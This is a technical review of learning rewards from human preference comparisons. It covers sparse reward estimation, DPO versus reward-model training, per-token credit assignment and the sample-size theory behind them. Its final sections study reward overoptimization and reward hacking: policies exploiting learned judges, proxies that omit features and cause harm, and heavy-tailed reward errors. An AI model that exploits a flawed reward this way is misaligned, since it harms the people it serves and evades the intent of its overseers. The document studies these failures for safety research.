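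To apply this rule, a developer needs a range of plausible reward models, and keeping track of that range is hard when a network has many parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the network vary only along 200 directions:

θ = A·z + θ*

Here θ contains all the network's parameters, θ* is a starting point from brief initial training, A is a fixed matrix, and z contains the 200 adjustable numbers. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter (a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements) revises the estimate of z and its uncertainty.

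On 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and navigating a maze, this method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives after 60 questions. Its version with randomly chosen questions also matched or beat the alternatives, so some of the saving comes from the small number of directions rather than the choice of questions. Limiting changes in the network's parameters to 200 directions is different from making the reward sparse, because moving along one direction can change the weight of every feature. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of modern language models.

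*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports much larger savings with a language model. Its method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to bring a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to the performance that a standard method reached with 200,000. The standard method compares only responses from the starting model. The new method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so later comparisons involve responses from the improved policy. It also tracks uncertainty about the reward and uses it to choose which responses to compare.

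The team extrapolates that the saving would grow to 1,000-fold at a million comparisons. The tenfold figure combines the effects of several changes. One of them, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, adds a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. This stops performance from collapsing late in training, so it helps the policy make better use of the reward model rather than making the comparisons more informative. None of the changes relies on the reward being sparse.

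In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimization, which collects comparisons from the current policy as it trains. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each update took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that pretrained models need little steering and that random responses from the current policy are already informative.

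The two results are easier to reconcile when their baselines and selection rules are compared. The DeepMind team's main comparison is with a method that never collects responses from the improved policy, whereas random selection in the other study already does. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, but then chose the pairs with the largest estimated reward difference, which are the pairs whose outcome the model predicts most confidently. At a difference of 3, the answer provides at most about 0.28 bits of information if the model is right. Their experiment is good evidence against this rule, but it doesn't show that choosing pairs by information gain would fail.

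### Why the curves don't reveal k or d

The point where a curve levels off depends on what the researchers measure, so the same training run can give very different estimates of k. Wang and colleagues used their 72B model to select the best of 256 responses. Its results on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge simply picks the better output, peaked after 600,000 forum comparisons. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million.

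The amount of data needed also depends on the learning method. If Asghari and colleagues can use fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard method's performance with 200,000, the standard method's curve partly reflects its own inefficiency. Pretraining and a low effective dimension can also speed up learning, even when the reward is dense.

A curve based on labels from a gold reward model also has the problem that it describes that model's reward rather than people's preferences. Asghari and colleagues also used simulated choices, from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They argue that this model is much larger than the one they trained, so its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But its choices may be complex in a different way from people's. A gold model gives each response one score, so it can't reproduce the patterns Bower and Balzano found,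 in which people attend to different features depending on the pair. One score per response also can't represent differences in taste between people. Zhou and Biyik found that none of the five methods predicted crowd workers' labels well, and they attribute this to disagreement between the workers.

The resulting bias could be in either direction. A gold model learned its reward from a limited set of comparisons, so it may ignore things that people care about, which would make its reward look too sparse. It may also have picked up arbitrary quirks that a smaller model has to imitate, which would make its reward look too dense. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

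To estimate k, researchers could freeze the language model, as Yao and colleagues did, and collect human votes on a fixed set of prompts. Several people would need to judge each test pair to show how much of the remaining loss comes from disagreement that no single reward could predict. Researchers could then fit sparse and dense rewards to increasingly large samples and compare the loss of each with the loss due to disagreement. The smallest differences would still be hard to measure, but at 10,000 comparisons the gap between 92 relevant features and 2,048 equally important ones should be about 0.1, which is large enough to detect with a few thousand test pairs.

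## What policy training does with a sparse reward

Developers still have to turn human comparisons into a policy. They can train a reward model first (the two-stage method) or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. Yao and colleagues left open how much a sparse reward helps the policy under either method. Later work suggests that DPO may not benefit from sparsity, because a policy that writes one token at a time can have a dense target to learn even when r* is sparse.

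### The reward inside a DPO policy

DPO starts from a formula for the policy that gets the most reward after the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) · e^(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, μ is the starting model and β is the strength of the drift penalty (not the L1 penalty, which earlier formulas also called β). Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, in the form that Nika and colleagues use:

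r*(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO puts the other term, β · log(π/μ), into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This term is called the implicit reward, and it is high when the policy is much more likely to write the response than the starting model was.

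In the apple-tree example, the reward difference between A and B was 1.1. With β at 0.1, a DPO policy has to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^11, or about 60,000. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this comes to only a few per cent per token.

### Why the policy has more to learn

DPO would have no disadvantage if a policy could score each response as a whole. Suppose the reward is βθ · x(y), where x(y) holds the features of the whole response, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to μ(y) · e^(θ · x(y)). The reward and the policy then have the same weights θ, so a sparse reward gives a sparse policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO and RLHF need equally many comparisons in this model, the one most earlier theory assumed.

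A language model has to choose the first token before it has written the rest. Its best choice depends on where each token is likely to lead. For each possible next token,

π*(token | text so far) ∝ μ(token | text so far) · e^(q*(token)/β)

For the last token of a response, q* is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token,

q*(token) = β · log( average of e^(q*(next token)/β) )

where the average is over the next tokens that the starting model might write. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived this result in 2024, in _From r to Q*_. When β is large, q* is close to the average reward that the starting model would go on to earn. When β is small, it is close to the best reward still within reach.

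For example, suppose an answer has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is "winter" and 0 if it is "spring". After "late", the starting model writes "winter" 90% of the time, and after "early" only 20% of the time. With β at 1, q* is log(0.9e + 0.1), or 0.93, for "late" and log(0.2e + 0.8), or 0.30, for "early". With β at 0.1, the values are 0.99 and 0.84. The reward doesn't depend on the first word, but the policy needs a different value for each first word because the starting model's probability of writing "winter" next is different.

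In a real response, the topic, phrasing and structure of the opening can all affect how the starting model continues. A reward with only a few non-zero weights can therefore produce a q* that depends on many features. A reward model only has to learn r*. Shi and colleagues think this explains why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for instance, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

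The two-stage method's final policy still depends on q*, since it also has to choose tokens based on what they lead to. But it learns to do this from responses that the policy samples and the reward model scores, whereas DPO has to learn it from the human comparisons.

### A task with two tokens

Nika and colleagues had already shown that the two methods can need different amounts of data when the reward and the policy have different numbers of features. Ignoring logarithms and the effect of the drift penalty, their bound on the shortfall in reward after n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward features and policy features. If the developer sets β to about √(d_P/n), DPO's term becomes √(d_P/n). DPO then needs about four times as many comparisons as the two-stage method if the policy has four times as many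 features as the reward. Shi and colleagues show that a gap can remain even when the reward and the policy both have d features.

In their task, a response consists of two tokens, a and b. The reward is

r*(a,b) = β · ( s · x(a) + first entry of x(a,b) )

The vector x(a) describes the first token by d features, and s gives non-zero weight to only k of them. The vector x(a,b) describes the second token in context and equals x(b), except that its first entry also includes w · x(a), where w is a dense weight vector.

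The reward model's input x(a,b) already supplies w · x(a), so the model only has to estimate the sparse weights s. For the policy, w · x(a) is the same for every second token, so it doesn't affect the choice of b. The policy has to account for it when choosing a, so its weights for the first token are s + w. With five features, for example, s might be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and w might be (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2). The reward model then has to find one non-zero weight, while the policy has to learn all five weights in (1.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2).

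Shi and colleagues apply the sparse estimation rates of Yao and colleagues to s and the ordinary dense rate to s + w. The table gives the results without constants. The last column shows how far the policy falls short of the best achievable reward, after subtracting the drift penalty.

| Method | Squared error in reward differences | Shortfall of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, L0 constraint | At most k·log(d)/n | At most √(d·k·log(d)/n) |
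| Reward model, L1 penalty | At most √(k·log(d)/n) | At most √d · (k·log(d)/n)^(1/4) |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | At most d/n | At most d/√n |
| DPO, any estimator | At least d/n | At least d²/n |

The extra factors of d in the last column arise because the policy may produce responses unlike those in the data. Shi and colleagues assume that the variation between compared responses is spread evenly over d directions, so each direction has only about 1/d of it. A policy can exploit a mistake along a single direction, where the comparisons provide little information.

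The lower bounds for DPO hold only when n is at least of order d²·log(d), which is about 32 million comparisons for 2,048 features. Putting this number and k = 92 into the formulas gives squared errors of about 0.00002 for the L0 constraint, 0.00006 for DPO and 0.005 for the L1 penalty. So where the lower bound for DPO holds, the theorem's guarantee for the L1 penalty is worse than that bound. The faster L1 rate from the earlier work requires the restricted eigenvalue condition, which the assumption of evenly spread variation violates when d is large. Only the L0 constraint has a proven advantage over DPO, and nobody can compute that estimator at this size.

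The gap in policy quality is even harder to establish. The two-stage guarantee is better than DPO's lower bound only when n is below about d³/(k·log(d)), which is 12 million comparisons in this example. But the lower bound only starts to apply at 32 million, so the theorem doesn't show a gap between the two policies at any sample size. With 20 relevant features, it would show one between about 32 million and 56 million comparisons. The missing constants could change all these figures, but public preference datasets are usually much smaller.

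### How much depends on the construction

The proof makes several assumptions that favour a clean separation. It fixes the weights for the second token at their true values in both methods. The second token repeats the first in every response in the data. The starting model's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first, so w affects the policy only through the reward. Shi and colleagues say their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the same intuition to hold.

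The most important assumption is that the reward model has access to w and DPO doesn't. On the pairs in the dataset, a response's reward is a dense function of its token, because both s and w contribute. The reward model does better because the features already supply w. The lower bound treats w as unknown, which is reasonable for ordinary DPO because it doesn't calculate w · x(a). But someone who knew the features and the starting model could calculate it, subtract it from the DPO policy's first-token scores and estimate the sparse remainder, so the theorem doesn't show that sparsity can't be recovered from a policy.

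The lower bound on policy quality also assumes a worst-case vocabulary. Most of its words have features that point in exactly the same direction as the error in the fitted weights, or the opposite direction. In effect, the words are chosen after seeing the fit. A real vocabulary is fixed beforehand and might expose much less of the error.

The recursion for q* holds without any of these assumptions, for responses of any length and any kind of network. The argument that a policy has more to learn is therefore more general than the theorem. How much denser q* is than r* in an actual language model remains an empirical question.

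### Evidence from trained models

Shi and colleagues compared DPO with ordinary reward modeling on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judge which response is better and which is safer. They used each method to train copies of GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons with three random seeds. When data were scarce, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of judgment.

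This supports the claim that DPO is the less efficient way to learn a reward, but the experiment doesn't measure sparsity. The researchers don't count the features either model uses or compare a sparse reward with a dense one. The setup they describe also has no L0 or L1 constraint, and without one the theorem gives the reward model no advantage. A dense reward that was easier to learn than its q* could produce the same result.

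In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine that broader possibility. Training with a reward model usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons, even though a reward model can only lose information that was in the comparisons and sampling more responses can't create new human preferences. They prove that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

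Their explanation for the difference is that many rewards are simpler than the policies that maximise them. In a maze, for example, a few successful routes may be enough to learn that the goal is good and walking through walls is bad. Learning the policy directly requires examples of which way to turn at every junction. If simple functions take less data to learn, it is easier to learn the reward first and then search only among policies that maximise a simple reward.

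To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both methods, so the choice of optimizer couldn't explain the results. For the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and a reward model ranked them. They then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

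The two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of human data. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, with no further human comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage added almost nothing, which is evidence against the idea that more sampled data simply makes optimization easier.

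A reward model that scored the whole response predicted held-out choices better than one whose score was a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding the comparison with the starting model, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. All three models had the same underlying network and training data, so the token-level forms of the reward were harder to learn. This fits the argument about q*, because a sum of token log-probabilities has to encode what each token leads to.

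Swamy and colleagues then looked for cases in which the advantage should disappear. The advantage shrank to about one point when summaries had only two words, which left little to plan. It vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written summary. A model would have to know that summary to score well, and could then write it out.

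Both results match the prediction, though the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. The reward model wasn't given the human-written summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy. The two-word test also changed the task and replaced human votes with GPT-4o's. Better evidence comes from a reward model much smaller than the policy, which selected summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, as one would expect if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

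Simplicity in this work means something like the depth of the calculation, not the number of non-zero weights. A reward that sums 2,048 features is dense but can still be far simpler than the policy that maximises it. The experiments therefore support learning a reward before a policy, whether or not the reward is sparse.

### When the policy can't express the reward

More data won't fix DPO if its policy class can't express the true reward, r*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, treats DPO as a search among the rewards that the policy class can express. DPO picks the reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If r* isn't among those rewards, the result depends on which pairs developers happened to collect.

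Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses, two with a reward of 12 and one with a reward of 0. In the policy's features, the bad response lies exactly halfway between the two good ones, so its implicit reward must be the average of theirs. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO gives every response the same implicit reward and leaves the policy where it started, with a 33% chance of writing the bad one. With a correct reward model and the same limited policy, the two-stage method can favour one good response and reduce the chance of the bad one to about 12%.

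Now suppose that the reward and β = 1 stay the same as in that example, but 80% of comparisons are between the first response and the third, and the other two pairs get 10% each. The DPO fit then predicts that the second response beats the third only 21% of the time, though people choose it almost every time. The policy's chance of writing this good response falls from 33% to about 5%, well below its 20% chance of writing the bad one.

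Near the starting model, the rewards that DPO can express are approximately linear in features that measure how each policy parameter changes the log-probability of a response. A reward based only on length may need weights on millions of these features, or a small policy may be unable to express it at all. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that it can fit rewards that the policy alone cannot express.

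Reward models can be too limited as well. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better with unlimited data:

| Reward model can express r* | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equally good |
| Yes | No | Two-stage method at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Either can be better |

In the last case, the two methods tie if they can express the same set of rewards. If a developer forces a dense r* into a sparse reward model with 92 features, the model can't express it, and DPO with a flexible policy would eventually do better. Shi and colleagues checked the middle rows of the table with GPT-2-large. The two-stage method won when they froze half of the policy's layers, and an online form of DPO won when they trained only the last part of the reward model. They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat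 standard reinforcement learning in the original DPO paper.

### One score for a whole response

Even with a reward model, policy training is difficult because the score usually comes only at the end of the response. Working out which tokens earned that score is called credit assignment.

The simplest algorithms credit every token with the full score, so when a response scores well, all its tokens become more likely, including the bad ones. These errors in credit average out over many responses, but slowly. Suppose each of 400 tokens adds an independent, equally noisy amount to the score. The full score then has 400 times the variance of a single token's contribution, so estimating one token's effect to a given precision takes about 400 times as many responses as it would if each token were scored separately.

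Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, reduces this noise by training a second network to predict the final score from the text so far. A token gets credit when it raises the prediction. Other algorithms reduce the noise by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average. This removes differences between prompts, but every token in a response still gets the same credit.

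### Deriving a score for each token

The formula for q* also gives per-token rewards. For the best policy, β · log(π*/μ) at each token equals the change in q* from the previous token. Over a response, these changes sum to the total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that a DPO policy implicitly assigns credit to individual tokens, even though it is trained only on comparisons of whole responses.

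In the two-word example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to begin with "late" or "early" and β is 1. The per-token rewards, rounded to two decimals, are as follows.

| Response | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| late winter | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| late spring | 0.27 | −0.93 | −0.67 |
| early winter | −0.37 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| early spring | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.67 |

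Both answers that end in "winter" have the same total reward. After "late", the starting model would probably have written "winter", so the second word gets little credit. After "early", "winter" was unlikely, so the second word gets most of the credit. The reward that came once, at the end, now comes at every word, but how it is divided depends on what the starting model tends to write. The same dependence made q* dense in features.

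The per-token scores are only as good as the policy's estimate of q*. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a model of this form on labels for whole responses and then use it to score individual reasoning steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep updating such a model during policy training and report faster learning than with outcome scores alone. Neither method needs people to label the steps. Shi and colleagues accept that such detailed scores are useful but argue that learning q* generally takes more data than learning r*.

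*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids learning q* by using the attention weights that an ordinary reward model already has. These weights set how much the model draws on each token when it computes the final score. The method divides the score among the tokens in proportion to their weights, so if the score is 2, a token with 30% of the attention gets 0.6. The total stays the same, and the paper shows that the redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged. In the paper's experiments, redistribution made training faster and more stable.

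Attention is an imperfect guide to credit, since a reward model can attend to a token that didn't raise the score. Even so, a poor division of the score would mainly slow training, because it doesn't change which policy is best. The method needs almost no extra computation and no new human judgments, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the reward model itself.

### Labels for steps or for outcomes

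Developers can also ask people to judge each step of a response, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision provides one judgment for the finished response. Process supervision is most common in mathematics, where a solution has clear steps and one wrong step can invalidate the rest. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels and found that a reward model trained on them picked correct solutions more reliably than one trained on outcomes.

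Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof applies to tasks in which the outcome is the sum of unseen step rewards, and it assumes that the data cover the relevant situations well enough. The result challenges the intuition that outcome labels contain too little information about the steps.

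Jia and colleagues show that good coverage of individual steps is enough to control the error over whole responses, even though the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. An outcome label can therefore be informative about responses that are not very similar to the labelled one. The outcomes of many overlapping responses constrain the step rewards, much as the totals of many different shopping baskets constrain the prices of the items.

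The result rules out an exponential advantage for step labels under these conditions, but a polynomial factor can still be large. If the data needed grew only in proportion to length, a 400-step response would need 400 times as much as a one-step response. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that existing algorithms use outcome labels efficiently. Jia and colleagues suggest that the practical advantage of process supervision may come from limitations of the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information.

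Experience with reasoning models has been consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) describes a model trained largely on whether its final answers were correct. The paper reports that process reward models were less useful, because intermediate steps are hard to judge automatically and policies tend to exploit a learned judge. In mathematics, though, a program can check large numbers of final answers with little compute. Outcome labels from people are much scarcer, so this success doesn't show that a few thousand human comparisons would be enough.

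### Human comparisons and sampled responses

A sparse reward reduces the number of human comparisons needed, and per-token scores reduce the number of sampled responses needed. These two effects are separate only if a reward model trained on the comparisons scores the policy's responses. For example, if each of the 76,300 comparisons in rm-static had its own prompt, sampling 25 responses per prompt, as Swamy and colleagues did, would produce about 1.9 million responses for the reward model to score. The policy could use all of them to learn where each token leads, without any more human comparisons.

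Ordinary DPO samples no new responses, so it has to learn the same thing from the 76,300 votes. The timing of the reward therefore affects how many human comparisons DPO needs, as well as how much computation. This is also why the two-stage method can keep its advantage without new human data in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues. They predict that the gap would close with unlimited comparisons, which would determine what the policy should do in every situation. On summarization, the gap showed no sign of closing with the human data they had.

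## What happens to the features a sparse reward leaves out

The guarantees of Yao and colleagues cover only the average error on the recorded pairs, but training moves the policy away from the responses in those pairs. A reward can have a low average error and still ignore a feature people care about a great deal if the two responses in a pair rarely differed in it, and the policy may then make such differences common.

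### How a rare feature becomes a common one

Suppose a few answers to the apple-tree question recommend using a chainsaw from a ladder, which lowers their true reward by 3. The starting model gives this advice once in 2,000 answers, so about one pair in a thousand has one response with the advice and one without. Giving this advice a weight of zero adds 0.009 to the average squared error and lowers accuracy on similar pairs by less than 0.05 percentage points.

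The L1 penalty from the frozen-backbone experiments would drop this feature. The two responses would differ in it in about 76 of rm-static's 76,300 comparisons. When the other features are neutral, a yes-or-no feature needs to differ in about √n comparisons, or 276 here, to be kept.

Now suppose the chainsaw answers are also more detailed. People like detail, so the learned reward correctly gives these answers an extra point for it, but their true reward is still 2 points lower than other answers'. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward multiplies the odds of a chainsaw answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. The share of such answers rises from 0.05% to 92%, and the average true reward falls by about 1.8.

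Dividing each feature by its typical variation before fitting would penalize rare features less. About 16 unanimous votes would then give the chainsaw feature some weight, even with a penalty strong enough to keep out chance correlations among 2,048 features. But collecting those 16 votes from random pairs takes about 16,000 comparisons, and a language model's hidden layer may have no single coordinate for the feature.

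### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving something out can eventually cause unlimited harm. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person always wants more of each. A robot maximizes a proxy, a stand-in for the person's utility that depends on only some of the attributes. The theorem has four main conditions:

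1. The proxy omits at least one attribute and increases with every attribute it includes.
2. The attributes share limited resources, so lowering one makes room to raise another.
3. The robot keeps optimizing until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.
4. Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for this to matter.

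Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Even from the state with the highest proxy score among those at or above that level, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. This raises the proxy score further, so a robot that keeps optimizing eventually moves to a state below that level.

For example, let the true utility be ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10. The table shows what happens when a robot maximizes different proxies.

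| What the robot maximizes | a | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b, the true utility | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 2 ln a + ln b | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 10 ln a + ln b | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| a alone, with b at least 0.01 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| a alone, with b at least 0.0001 | 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

Giving feature a ten times too much weight lowers utility by 1.1 units. Omitting feature b lowers it by 5.5 units when b can fall to 0.01, and by more if b can fall further. Even a small weight on b protects it, unlike a weight of zero, because the last units of b are so valuable.

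The loss from leaving features out can also be limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, which leaves a utility of about 14.

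Language models only partly meet the theorem's conditions. In a short answer, adding caveats leaves less room for instructions, but an answer can become more accurate without becoming less polite. Developers also stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum. The theorem therefore gives a mechanism for the fragility-of-value argument but doesn't predict how much harm a particular RLHF run will cause.

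The danger comes from giving zero weight to relevant features, so the theorem also isn't an argument for dense rewards as such. A proxy that includes 2,047 of 2,048 relevant attributes still omits one, so the theorem applies to it. If the true reward has only 92 relevant features and the learned reward includes all of them, the theorem doesn't apply.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses how much data it would take to avoid such errors when a very capable agent maximizes a fixed learned reward over outcomes. It gives a minimum for how much information the learned reward must contain about the true one for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an unrelated reward would score about 0.01, and the agent has on average at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular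 outcome. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, which takes at least that many comparisons.

But the proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about another. An extension lets outcomes in the same group share a reward, but the groups are still independent. Sparse rewards are close to the opposite case, because a few weights determine the reward of every outcome. The bound is therefore a reason for caution about very complex preferences, but it is weak evidence about preferences that really are sparse.

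### When an omission lowers the true reward

Omitting a feature doesn't always lower the true reward. Suppose the true reward is linear and the features of the starting model's responses follow a joint bell curve with covariance matrix Σ. The best policy for a learned reward with weights θ̂ then changes the average true reward by

(1/β) · θ* · Σθ̂

where θ* holds the true weights. If the features are independent and θ̂ equals θ* with some weights set to zero, the change is always positive. The policy misses gains from the omitted features, but harder training never makes the true reward fall.

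Omitting features from the reward does harm only if they trade off against the rewarded ones. Suppose detail and safety have true weights of 1 and 3, equal variance, and a correlation of −0.5. Optimizing a learned reward that includes only detail then lowers safety by half a unit for each unit of detail added. Each unit of detail changes the true reward by 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, so the true reward falls from the start.

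In this linear model, the true reward either keeps rising or keeps falling as the drift penalty weakens, so the model can't explain a true reward that rises and then falls. That pattern could occur because people value each further unit of detail less, as in the logarithmic example, or because features that occurred together in the original responses no longer do so in new ones.

### What the measurements show

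In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained reward models on choices made by a fixed gold reward model, then optimized responses against the trained models. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the drift from the starting model and later declined. Gao and his coauthors didn't find a similarly clean rule for how the amount of preference data changed the curve.

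The later survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimization in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses. It argues that stronger optimization pushes the policy into the null space of the reward model, meaning directions of change that don't affect the reward. But a single linear reward over 2,048 features has 2,047 independent directions of this kind whether it is sparse or dense, so spreading the weights over more features only changes which directions they are.

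*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides a more recent test. Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the stories used to train smaller judges. The smaller judges then chose between new stories that a policy wrote during training with an online form of DPO.

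A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering rose to an Elo rating of 803 under the gold judge, then fell to 501. A gap of 302 Elo points normally means that the higher-rated side wins about 85% of the time. By the end of training, the policy rated lower than one trained with an untrained copy of the judge, which reached 542.

Accuracy on existing stories didn't predict which judge would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

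These results support the claim that a small average error on recorded pairs is not enough, but they don't show whether omitted features or misestimated weights caused the fall. The same is true of the 2022 experiments. A smaller judge may lack a feature that the gold judge uses, or have it but weight it badly. The gold judge may also become unreliable on stories unlike the human-written ones it was trained on. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from the two kinds of judge, those from the immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

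Variety across stories does seem to be a feature the reward left out. In one run with an immediate-answer judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak rating had the same opening line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so its score couldn't reflect repetition across hundreds of them. This omission can't explain the fall in gold ratings, however, because the gold judge also compares two stories at a time.

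To separate the two causes, researchers could list the features that distinguish a policy's late responses from its responses at peak performance, then check how much weight the reward model gives each one. A feature with no weight would suggest omission, and one with too much weight would suggest misestimation.

### Limits on drift

A stronger drift penalty would prevent most of the harm in the chainsaw example. With β at 0.2 instead of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a chainsaw answer by about 150 instead of 22,000, so chainsaw answers reach 7% of the total instead of 92%. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a learned reward with very little information about the true reward can improve on an uninformed policy if the optimization is weak enough.

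How well a drift penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error of at least size t is 1/t². A policy that gives responses with errors of a million or more just 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 points of learned reward. Its drift, measured as the average of log(π/μ), is only about 0.02, and the true reward need not improve.

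When errors are light-tailed, large ones are so unlikely that a policy must drift far to find them. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. But light tails don't prevent the loss of features that compete with the rewarded ones. In the example with detail and safety, every feature has light tails, and the true reward still falls from the start.

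Strict limits on drift also prevent useful changes. When Raychev and colleagues varied the DPO drift penalty for an immediate-answer judge, the weakest setting gave the best result, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 at β = 0.002 compared with 357 at β = 0.1. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the stricter limits may mainly have slowed improvement. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

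The penalty measures how improbable the policy's responses have become, regardless of what changed. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one in 2,000 responses to every response incurs the same penalty whether the behaviour is dangerous advice or a helpful diagram. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more selective limit that requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it was. Gains in a suitable proxy then equal gains in true utility. But to enforce this limit, a developer would have to detect changes in attributes that nobody has listed.

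Another common safeguard is to train several reward models and distrust responses that get conflicting scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimization. They may help less when an L1 penalty removes the same rare feature from every model, because all the models would then give a chainsaw answer a high score.

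### Comparing the policy's new responses

New comparisons can reveal an omitted feature once the policy starts using it. Among 800 pairs of answers from the starting model, we would expect fewer than one pair to differ in whether the answers recommend the chainsaw. If 92% of the trained policy's answers recommend it, about 120 of 800 new pairs would differ, enough for the feature to get a nonzero weight even under the L1 penalty. If every answer recommended it, no new pair would differ, so developers should also compare new answers with ones from the earlier model.

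Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy with only a few attributes can work if the person keeps updating it. At each update, the person chooses the attributes whose increase would currently add the most utility for the resources used. In the logarithmic example, utility starts at 2.77, with a = 2 and b = 8. A proxy that includes only a raises utility until it peaks at 3.22, when a reaches 5. At that point, the person has to stop the robot or change the proxy.

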